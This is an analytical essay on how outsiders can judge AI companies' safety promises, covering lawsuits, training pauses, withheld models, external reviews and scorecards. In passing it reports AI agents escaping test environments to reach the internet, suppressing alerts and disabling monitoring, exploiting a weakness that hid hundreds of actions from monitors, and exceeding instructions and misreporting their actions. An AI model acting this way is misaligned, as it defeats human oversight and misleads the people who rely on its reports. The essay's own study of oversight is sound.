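False claims about current practice are the easiest to challenge. In 2020 the FTC alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which would have prevented even Zoom from seeing users' calls, while it held keys that could have given it access. A broken promise about future conduct is harder to challenge, as with testimony to lawmakers, unless the company never meant to keep it or left it on its website after abandoning the practice.

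The FTC's case is also stronger if consumers gave something up because they relied on the promise. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share its customers' data and then offered the data for sale. The customers could not take their data back. Few people pay for a chatbot because its developer has promised to pause training at some future threshold, so the FTC might struggle to show that breaking that promise affected their choices. It would have a stronger case if a business bought an AI agent because the developer said it monitors its agents.

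A first violation often carries no fine. Zoom paid none, but it agreed to an order that required a security programme and regular outside assessments. Breaking such an order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on privacy. An FTC order could turn an AI company's voluntary safety practice into a binding duty, usually for 20 years.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. *OpenAI Report Card* describes this as part of a wider inquiry into whether leading AI companies are violating consumer protection law by putting consumers at risk. Such a demand works much like a subpoena and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation. The September 2026 White House accord does not make clear whether a favourable audit under it would protect a company from legal action,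 a question the Cato Institute raises.

States have similar laws and have moved faster. In August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told Altman that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection laws, and demanded that it preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT is broader. It includes four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices and accuses OpenAI and Altman of misrepresenting what their systems could do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

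California's suit against OpenAI is the most direct test of a company's statements about how it develops its models. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

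These allegations concern what OpenAI said it was already doing, so the state doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a promise about the future, but it must identify misleading statements and prove they were likely to deceive people. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out his company for a problem every major AI developer has found. Other companies' accidents don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing accurate, though they may be a good argument for industry-wide rules. No court has ruled on the claims.

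International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents against both the nonprofit and the company, the total would be only $400,000. But a court may instead count each misleading statement as a violation, and a company can make many of them. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation. California is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order to change OpenAI's practices, either of which could matter more than the penalties.

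Private groups can sue under the same law, but only if they have lost money or property. On 12 November four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The nonprofits will probably have to show that the companies' conduct forced them to divert resources, which California's highest court accepted as a loss in a 2023 case. Tyler Whitmer, one of the nonprofits' lawyers, also co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI. That is a reason for caution about the review's judgements, though much of the review rests on public documents.

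### Vague assurances to investors

Securities law protects people who buy shares, and it covers safety claims that would matter to them. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement of fact, but courts usually dismiss lawsuits over puffery, which is praise or reassurance too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

A leading case is *Singh v. Cigna*, which a federal appeals court in New York decided in 2019. Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures to comply with the law, and its code of ethics stressed integrity. Regulators then found serious failures and stopped Cigna from enrolling new customers in some of its plans. Cigna's share price fell, and shareholders sued. The court ruled against them because the statements were too generic to assure anyone that Cigna was complying.

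The judges contrasted this with the 2014 case of JinkoSolar, a Chinese manufacturer of solar panels. In its prospectus, JinkoSolar described its pollution equipment and said environmental teams were on duty 24 hours a day. Shareholders alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The same court let their case proceed, because these details would have given investors a false picture of how well the company was controlling its pollution.

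An AI developer that tells investors "we are deeply committed to safety" is therefore in much the same position as Cigna. If it writes that "automated monitors check every agent we test" when they check only half, its position is closer to JinkoSolar's. The second statement is more useful to investors because a court could determine whether it is false.

### What the share offerings disclose

Anthropic's prospectus is public, and investors who bought shares in the offering could sue if its account of the company's training delay were materially false. They would not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. The disclosure is much weaker evidence about future delays than about this one, since accurately reporting a delay does not commit a company to another.

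OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a public offering in June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot yet compare its account of its safety policies with Anthropic's. US rules let a company keep its drafts confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The prospectus should also show whether the nonprofit will keep its power to appoint the company's directors and whether the safety committee will keep its right of approval.

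Readers can compare a prospectus's description of the business with its list of risks. A company might praise its safeguards in the description but warn in the list that they "may fail". That warning does not protect the company if the failure has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had discovered a serious privacy problem and then referred them to general warnings about such problems. A developer whose agents have already escaped from tests would take a similar risk if it wrote only that they might escape.

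### Does liability make promises vaguer?

Large fines can lead companies to promise less. Courts that punish precise claims and excuse vague ones can have a similar effect, because they give a company's lawyers a reason to remove the precise claims. Suppose a company could say either that it takes monitoring seriously or that its monitors cover every agent test. The vague statement brings in $1 million in extra sales and carries no legal risk. The precise one brings in $5 million, but there is a 5% chance that it is false and leads to a costly judgment. Spending $1 million to check the company's records would cut that chance to 1%. With these invented figures, the best choice depends on the size of the judgment.

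| Loss if the claim is false | Vague claim | Precise claim, unchecked | Precise claim, checked | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | $4.5 million | $3.9 million | Precise, unchecked |
| $200 million | $1 million | −$5 million | $2 million | Precise, checked |
| $600 million | $1 million | −$25 million | −$2 million | Vague |

Some liability is useful because it makes a company check a claim before publishing it, but too much leads the company to publish only statements too vague to inform outsiders. A legal duty to disclose specific facts would prevent this. Without such a duty, customers and investors can still ask the company for a precise claim and draw conclusions if it refuses.

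Companies can also be specific at little legal risk by reporting what they have already done. "Our monitors ran on 97% of agent tests last quarter" is safe if the company counted correctly, and outsiders learn more from it than from a promise to monitor every test.

Vague wording may protect a company less from regulators than from shareholders. Consumer protection laws cover unfair conduct as well as misleading statements, and California is suing OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, a claim the company could have faced even if it had said nothing about its testing.

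The California suit may, however, make companies less willing to admit problems. The state cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other companies' lawyers may decide it is safer not to publish such findings. But the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Regulators could encourage candour by seeking lower penalties from companies that promptly disclose their own failures.

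## Delays, pauses and withheld models as evidence

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for weeks, and each withheld a finished model from general release. Actions like these can be better evidence than an announcement, because a company that stops work loses time or money whether or not anyone believes its reasons. To judge this evidence, an outsider has to estimate what the company gave up, ask whether it would have done the same for other reasons, and find out whether anyone outside the company can confirm what it did.

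Readers can infer little about the cost of a pause from its length. Suppose a company halts a training run for two weeks on 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. The chips cost about $67 million over that time. If the company moves three-quarters of them to other work, it wastes only about $17 million. But if all of them stand idle and the halt also delays a product that would have earned $10 million a day, the company loses about $207 million. In either case, the company could truthfully announce that it "paused training for two weeks". Companies rarely say what their chips did during a pause or whether the paused work was holding up a release.

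### GPT-4's system card and Claude's delay

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 with Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 that described the model's dangers and the work of more than 50 outside experts who helped test it. Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023.

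CSET judged Anthropic's decision to delay its release a more effective signal than OpenAI's system card. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by waiting until a competitor had released a similar product. CSET classed this as an installment cost and thought Anthropic was trying to establish an industry norm against rushing. Researchers welcomed the system card, but OpenAI had already overshadowed it by releasing ChatGPT the previous November, which pushed Google and others to rush out their own chatbots. CSET calls sending more than one signal "multivalent signaling" and warns that the signals can contradict each other.

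Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, was a director of OpenAI. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to her about the paper and told colleagues that it could damage OpenAI while the FTC was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. The board dismissed Altman that month, he returned within days, and Toner left the board. She later said that after the paper appeared, he had lied to other directors to try to remove her. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety.

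The dispute doesn't settle whether the comparison was fair. If Toner's seat on the board gave her a bias, it should have favoured OpenAI, and her report did not. But Anthropic's delay had other possible explanations. The company was young, had little computing capacity and had never served millions of users. It announced a cloud partnership with Google in February 2023, less than six weeks before it released Claude, as one would expect if capacity had been the obstacle.

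Anthropic also knew less about what it was giving up than readers know now. ChatGPT's success surprised even OpenAI, so in mid-2022 Anthropic may have expected to lose few sales by waiting. The value of a chatbot was obvious after ChatGPT's release in November, and Anthropic still waited more than three months, but a shortage of chips could also explain that delay.

The best evidence for Anthropic's explanation is that Amodei seems to have given it before he needed it. Gwern Branwen recalls hearing in a conversation in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, that Anthropic would let others raise the standard. This timing makes it less likely that the company invented a noble reason for a delay it could not avoid.

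The length of a delay proves little by itself. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it, about as long as Anthropic's delay. Few people remember that wait as restraint, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during it.

### Five decisions in 2026

The table gives the basic facts about the main cases from April to October.

| Decision | Length | Trigger | What continued | Outside evidence |
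|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | From 7 April, with no planned public release | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Access for selected partners | UK government tests of a later Mythos model |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Smaller training runs, other research and product work | A White House official knew of Astra's delay |
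| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | "Several weeks"; some were still paused on 31 August | Three break-ins by Claude models and unauthorised actions in a UK test | Other training | The UK testers reported their incident, but could not vouch for the pause |
| OpenAI pauses training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Sales, and the launch of two other models | A public record of a software flaw that OpenAI found |
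| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No new release date | The model exceeded its instructions and misreported its actions | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | UK tests of its predecessor only |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, it gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that defenders could prepare before attackers had similar tools.

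Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos, the most capable model it had built, but it still had other models to sell, and the partners could become valuable customers. It also gained publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors how powerful it is. And if Mythos was too expensive to run for everyone, Anthropic might have had to limit access anyway.

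Later tests count against the idea that the danger was only marketing. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Mythos 5, a later model in the same line. Anthropic's own figures are harder to confirm. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools or very large computing budgets. It added that such practices are common in the industry.

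By August, Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5, which runs without them, was available only to partners. This fits Anthropic's stated reason better than a shortage of chips, because Anthropic restricted only the model without the safeguards. But Anthropic may have obtained more chips in the meantime, and it has not published the figures that would rule this out.

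### OpenAI's two training pauses

When OpenAI announced its August pause, it said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million, which is the nearest outside figure but does not measure the cost of the pause.

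OpenAI did disclose one continuing cost. Its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the use it monitors. This may be better evidence than the pause because OpenAI pays for it every day and could save money by quietly cutting back, although outsiders can't see whether it has.

OpenAI announced the pause four weeks after admitting its agents' part in the attack, so it is natural to suspect damage control. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company told reporters the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The case of Astra gives this some support, because the model had no part in the attack and OpenAI's own framework called for safeguards at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily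 told the government it would delay the model. Astra came out in early September, but OpenAI had never announced a release date, so outsiders could not work out how long the delay was.

The second pause came less than a month after the largest run restarted. On 20 September a model in training got around the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert as false within 30 minutes. If this was a top-priority alert, the monitoring worked but staff took far too long to stop the run.

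This time OpenAI stopped more of its work, including testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools. But it kept selling models, and launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the same period (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

The pause produced results that are hard to explain as public relations. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its test environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company admitting this. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers have since published a record of the flaw and released updated versions. Anyone can check that record, though it doesn't show how much training OpenAI had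 stopped.

The fixes to OpenAI's own systems are less certain. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have praised it for a pause that had already ended.

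### Anthropic's paused environments

A training environment is a set of practice tasks on which a model earns rewards. Anthropic paused its riskier environments, which gave models chances to hack or cheat, while it built a monitor that could step in immediately. It also paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed.

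Anthropic announced the pause after most of it was over. On 14 August, it had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably already paused the environments by then. The August statement is compatible with the later announcement, since the first concerned whole models and the second particular training tasks, but a reader of the first would not have guessed the second. Marketing is also an unlikely motive for the pause, because a company seeking publicity would have mentioned it sooner.

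A less noticed decision from the spring is stronger evidence because the July incidents cannot have prompted it. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features.

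But Anthropic would have had commercial reasons for the freeze. A model that learns to cheat on practice tasks is also worse at real ones, and better security protects the company's trade secrets. Outsiders heard about the freeze only in August, when it helped Anthropic show that it had been careful before the incidents. METR was due to review the incidents and would be better able than readers to check this account.

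Anthropic admitted in a follow-up that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Such an admission is more believable than praise for its own pause, because the company gains little by making it.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed for long tasks with little human help, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks, but more likely to continue without permission.

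How much OpenAI loses depends on what it does next, and reports disagreed about whether it had paused the release or cancelled the model. It would waste the money spent on training if it abandoned the model, but would lose mainly time if it retrained the model and sold it a few months later. The previous model was less than four weeks old and still selling, so OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than a company with an ageing product.

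Waiting also made business sense. Customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, and regulators were already investigating OpenAI. The decision may still have been sincere, but a company with little interest in safety might have made it too.

No outsider appears to have published tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without the scores, readers can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard was or whether an earlier model would have met it.

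Different safety tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, as happened with GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one of OpenAI's tests, it never tried to attack the surrounding security systems, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time. In a different simulation run by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Both sets of tests ran without the usual safeguards, and the institute warned that GPT-6 Astra may have behaved differently because it realised it was in a simulation. OpenAI relied largely on its own tests when it released GPT-6 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

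### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation for a pause implies something different about when it starts, what it covers and what ends it.

| Explanation | What one would expect | Facts that would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence | Work resumes when the safeguards pass a test, even if that takes longer than planned | The test, the result and the date of each |
| Damage control | The pause starts when the public learns of an incident and ends when attention fades | The date of the internal order to stop |
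| Scarce computing capacity | Work resumes, or the model goes on sale, when new chips arrive | How the company used its chips before, during and after |
| Marketing | The company publicises the model's power and gives up few sales | Lost orders, and outside tests of the claimed abilities |

By this standard, OpenAI's September pause looks more like prudence than its August pause did, because the September one began before the public knew of the incident and led to specific repairs. The company's internal records would be stronger evidence.

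The strength of a delay, pause or withheld model as evidence depends on what triggered it. Suppose that after a public scandal, 90% of careful companies would pause, and so would 70% of companies that care only about their image. The ratio is about 1.3, so the pause is weak evidence of care. If 30% of careful companies would pause over a problem that nobody outside had noticed, but only 5% of the others would, the ratio is 6. These rates are invented, but they show why Anthropic's April freeze could count for more than its August pause, if METR or someone else can confirm the freeze.

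A company can sincerely want to prevent an accident while also hoping that investors notice its caution. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in 2026. An outsider who wants to predict what a company will do next should ask whether it would take the same precautions if nobody outside knew about them.

### Willing once, free the next time

A pause shows that a company would accept a certain cost under certain conditions. If it gave up $50 million while its main rival was also slowing down, outsiders learned little about whether it would give up $5 billion while the rival sped ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest run and Anthropic was probably still holding back some of its training, so neither was giving the other a clear lead. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) observed that "neither is stopping".

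Anthropic's history shows how conditions change. The company showed restraint with Claude in 2022 but was competing for the lead two years later. It slowed down in the summer of 2026 even though it had dropped its commitment to pause.

Repeated pauses are better evidence than a single one because they suggest a habit. OpenAI stopped twice in about two months, and it stopped more the second time. But perverse incentives can change what a signal means, a problem Rosenstock raises. If investors and lawmakers reward companies for pausing, a company with a late product or a shortage of chips has a reason to call the delay a safety pause.

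A company can commit to pausing by saying in advance what will make it stop and what will let it resume. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote of "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient. It could instead promise to stop tool-using training of its most capable models whenever one reaches the internet without permission, and to resume only after an outside evaluator has checked the repairs. In September, OpenAI voluntarily stopped such training after a model reached the internet without permission. Waiting for an outside check would have been harder, since three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood had still not verified the repairs to the weaknesses they had found.

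## Checking whether a commitment was kept

Once a deadline has passed or a model is on sale, an outsider can ask whether the company did what it promised. People tend to answer according to how much they already trust the company, so it helps to follow the same steps every time:

1. Turn the promise into a yes-or-no question, with a date, in the company's own terms.
2. List the evidence that would settle the question.
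3. Note who holds that evidence.
4. Record the answer as "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

The table applies these steps to four promises.

| Question | Evidence | Who holds it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did xAI publish an updated safety policy by 10 May 2025? | xAI's website and archived copies | Anyone | No |
| Did Anthropic follow its February 2026 risk report with another within six months? | The reports | Anyone | Yes, in August |
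| Did at least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full August report? | Distribution records | Anthropic and its staff | Cannot tell |
| Has OpenAI spent a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 on controlling superintelligent AI? | Usage records | OpenAI | Cannot tell; the four years end in July 2027 |

"Cannot tell" has to stay separate from "kept" and "broken". Suppose a company made ten promises, and outsiders can confirm that it kept four and broke one. It has then kept between 40% and 90% of them. Counting the five unknowns as broken, as the study of the 2023 White House commitments did, gives 40%, and leaving them out gives 80%, so a single figure depends mostly on how the scorer treats the unknowns.

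A conditional promise is untested until its condition is met. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if the company has a clear lead over its rivals. Recording that promise as kept before the situation arises would give Anthropic credit for something it has not had to do.

### From test result to safety claim

System cards and risk reports are the easiest evidence to get. They can show which tests a company reported and what results it gave. They are weaker evidence that the results support the company's conclusion. To check that, a reader has to follow the whole argument.

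Take Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) makes it possible to reconstruct the argument:

1. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.
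2. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest extra tooling. The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.
3. Five of the 16 people gave a different answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either had another threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
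4. Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."
5. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and rated the risk of catastrophe very low.

METR (2026) found problems at nearly every step. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, each would have ticked "Unlikely" and Anthropic could still have written the same sentence. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed these people hard, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

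The last step also has a gap, because an AI system could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field. A company's conclusion can therefore be right even when its published evidence does not establish it, so an outsider should record separate judgements of the conclusion and the evidence.

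Zach Stein-Perlman makes this criticism more generally, arguing that companies' reports on dangerous capabilities mostly don't support their claims. He wants companies to publish their results and explain how they interpret them. He also wants better elicitation, which means the effort testers make to get a model's best performance.

Test results can depend heavily on elicitation, the methods used to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of attempts. A test that allows one attempt will measure a 20% success rate, but someone who can make ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated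 its models.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compared eight release documents from four companies and found that some make the argument easier to follow than others. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta gave the risk both before and after safeguards, so readers can see how much depends on the safeguards. In the system card for o1, OpenAI warned that its test results were a lower bound on the risk and that the released model might perform differently from the one it had tested. Such warnings make a claim more believable, but they also mean readers can't treat a good test result as a guarantee about the released model.

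### What external reviewers may see and publish

An external reviewer can examine information that isn't in the published document, but the company largely sets the terms of the review. The table compares the rules in section 3.6 of Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy with the terms of METR's review, which Anthropic arranged as a pilot.

| Question | Anthropic's rules, July 2026 | METR's review, March to May 2026 |
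|---|---|---|
| When does a review happen? | When a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks | By agreement |
| What do reviewers see? | Every section goes to at least one reviewer, with only the redactions that the law makes necessary | One section, with a confidential supplement that included the survey questions |
| Who selects them? | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | Anthropic, before the trust had that power |
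| Who pays? | Not specified, but reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic | METR's account of the process mentions no fee |
| Who controls publication? | Reviewers, except for confidential information | Anthropic could redact or veto the review and did neither |
| How long does it take? | Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | 52 days from first access to final text |

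As written, the current rules are a clear improvement on the pilot. A company's veto over publication matters even if it is never used, because readers see only the reviews the company was willing to release. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions, and it got those terms for its embedded team that October.

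The rules also have weaknesses. Anthropic's models may not count as highly capable for some time, and until they do, a review will happen only if the company or the trust wants one. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and said it should at least request one next time.

Since July, Anthropic has also been able to divide a report among several reviewers, so each chapter can go to someone with the relevant expertise. But if one chapter describes a model that is good at hiding its actions and another describes patchy monitoring, reviewers who each see only one of those chapters might miss the danger of the two together.

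How reviewers are paid is harder to settle. Under its rules, Anthropic should not choose reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewer that gets half its income from them could still qualify, and would have a financial reason to soften its criticism. Illinois deals with payment more directly by barring any audit fee that depends on the result.

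The reviewers in both columns of the table assess an argument that the company wrote. An evaluator can instead build its own case, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That pilot assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort to add and shows readers whether the missing text matters.

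Anthropic has also promised to commission a third party, about once a year, to review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could check the distribution records for the August report and change the table's "cannot tell" to a yes or no. But the review will not judge whether the safeguards work, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the review.

### What staff can reveal

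Employees see things that a company leaves out of its reports and that an outside reviewer may not think to ask about. Jan Leike's complaint about computing power, discussed in an earlier section, is an example. But a single employee may know only part of the story, and one who has fallen out with the company may tell it unfairly.

Two kinds of agreement can keep staff quiet. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal private information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they reveal nothing private. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms and could cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports and let him keep the shares. His refusal was a costly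 signal, but a system of checks should not depend on people accepting such a large financial loss.

Whistleblower laws override some of these agreements. California protects certain employees who report safety violations to the Attorney General. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it.

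These whistleblower protections are poorly suited to AI safety commitments. They mostly cover reports to officials, so an employee who goes to a journalist takes a much larger risk. They also tend to require a suspected breach of the law, and breaking a purely voluntary promise may not be illegal. An employee who sees OpenAI depart from its Frontier Governance Framework, which California can enforce, is therefore better protected than one who sees it break a promise made in a blog post.

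Anthropic fills part of the gap with promises. Staff can report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The options include an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update its board every quarter. It also says that no non-disparagement clause will prevent staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists. Outsiders may still not learn of a breach, because Anthropic says only that it "may" give public notice of a serious confirmed one.

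A company's written policy can also differ from how it treats people. The Future of Life Institute rated Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but judged that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

### Three scorecards

Few people have time to check dozens of promises themselves, so many rely on published scores. The three best-known scorecards measure different things.

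The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing to governance. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates how well companies' safety policies manage risk. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), covers 13 companies, whose average score was about 41.

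The table shows results for five companies. SaferAI's figures are from 2025. It updated its ratings in July 2026, so the current ones may differ. The transparency scores come from Aigazine.

| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, frameworks only | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 35% | 46 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% | 41 (Google) |
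| Meta | D+ | C- | 22% | 31 |
| xAI | F | D | 18% | Bottom group |

All three put Anthropic ahead of the other four, but they differ on Google. Google trails OpenAI on safety but beats it on transparency, and SaferAI placed it below Meta and barely above xAI. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, explained that Google does some good safety research but makes few solid commitments in its policies. The Safety Index credits research in a separate domain, so Google does better on that index overall.

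The scorecards also differ in how strict they are and what they cover. SaferAI rated every company's risk management "weak" or worse, whereas the Safety Index gave Anthropic's framework a B-. The Index gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, while the transparency index gave it less than half marks. The Safety Index covers topics such as incident reporting and the instructions a company gives its chatbot. The transparency index also covers the sources of training data, which companies guard closely but which matter little to most safety promises. IBM scored 95 on the transparency index but does not appear in the Safety Index, which mainly includes companies with the most capable models.

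Agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, because scorecards can share methods and evidence. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own experts did the grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides risk management into the same four areas and applies 65 weighted criteria to 12 companies' frameworks. All three scorecards could therefore give similar scores while overlooking the same problem.

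The scorers also have views of their own. One indicator in the Safety Index is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which was part of a campaign the institute itself organised. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing models, which users can download and modify. That may be fair for some safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral ignored the institute's survey. News reports are a poor substitute for the scorecards. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* at one point swaps DeepSeek and Z.ai, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

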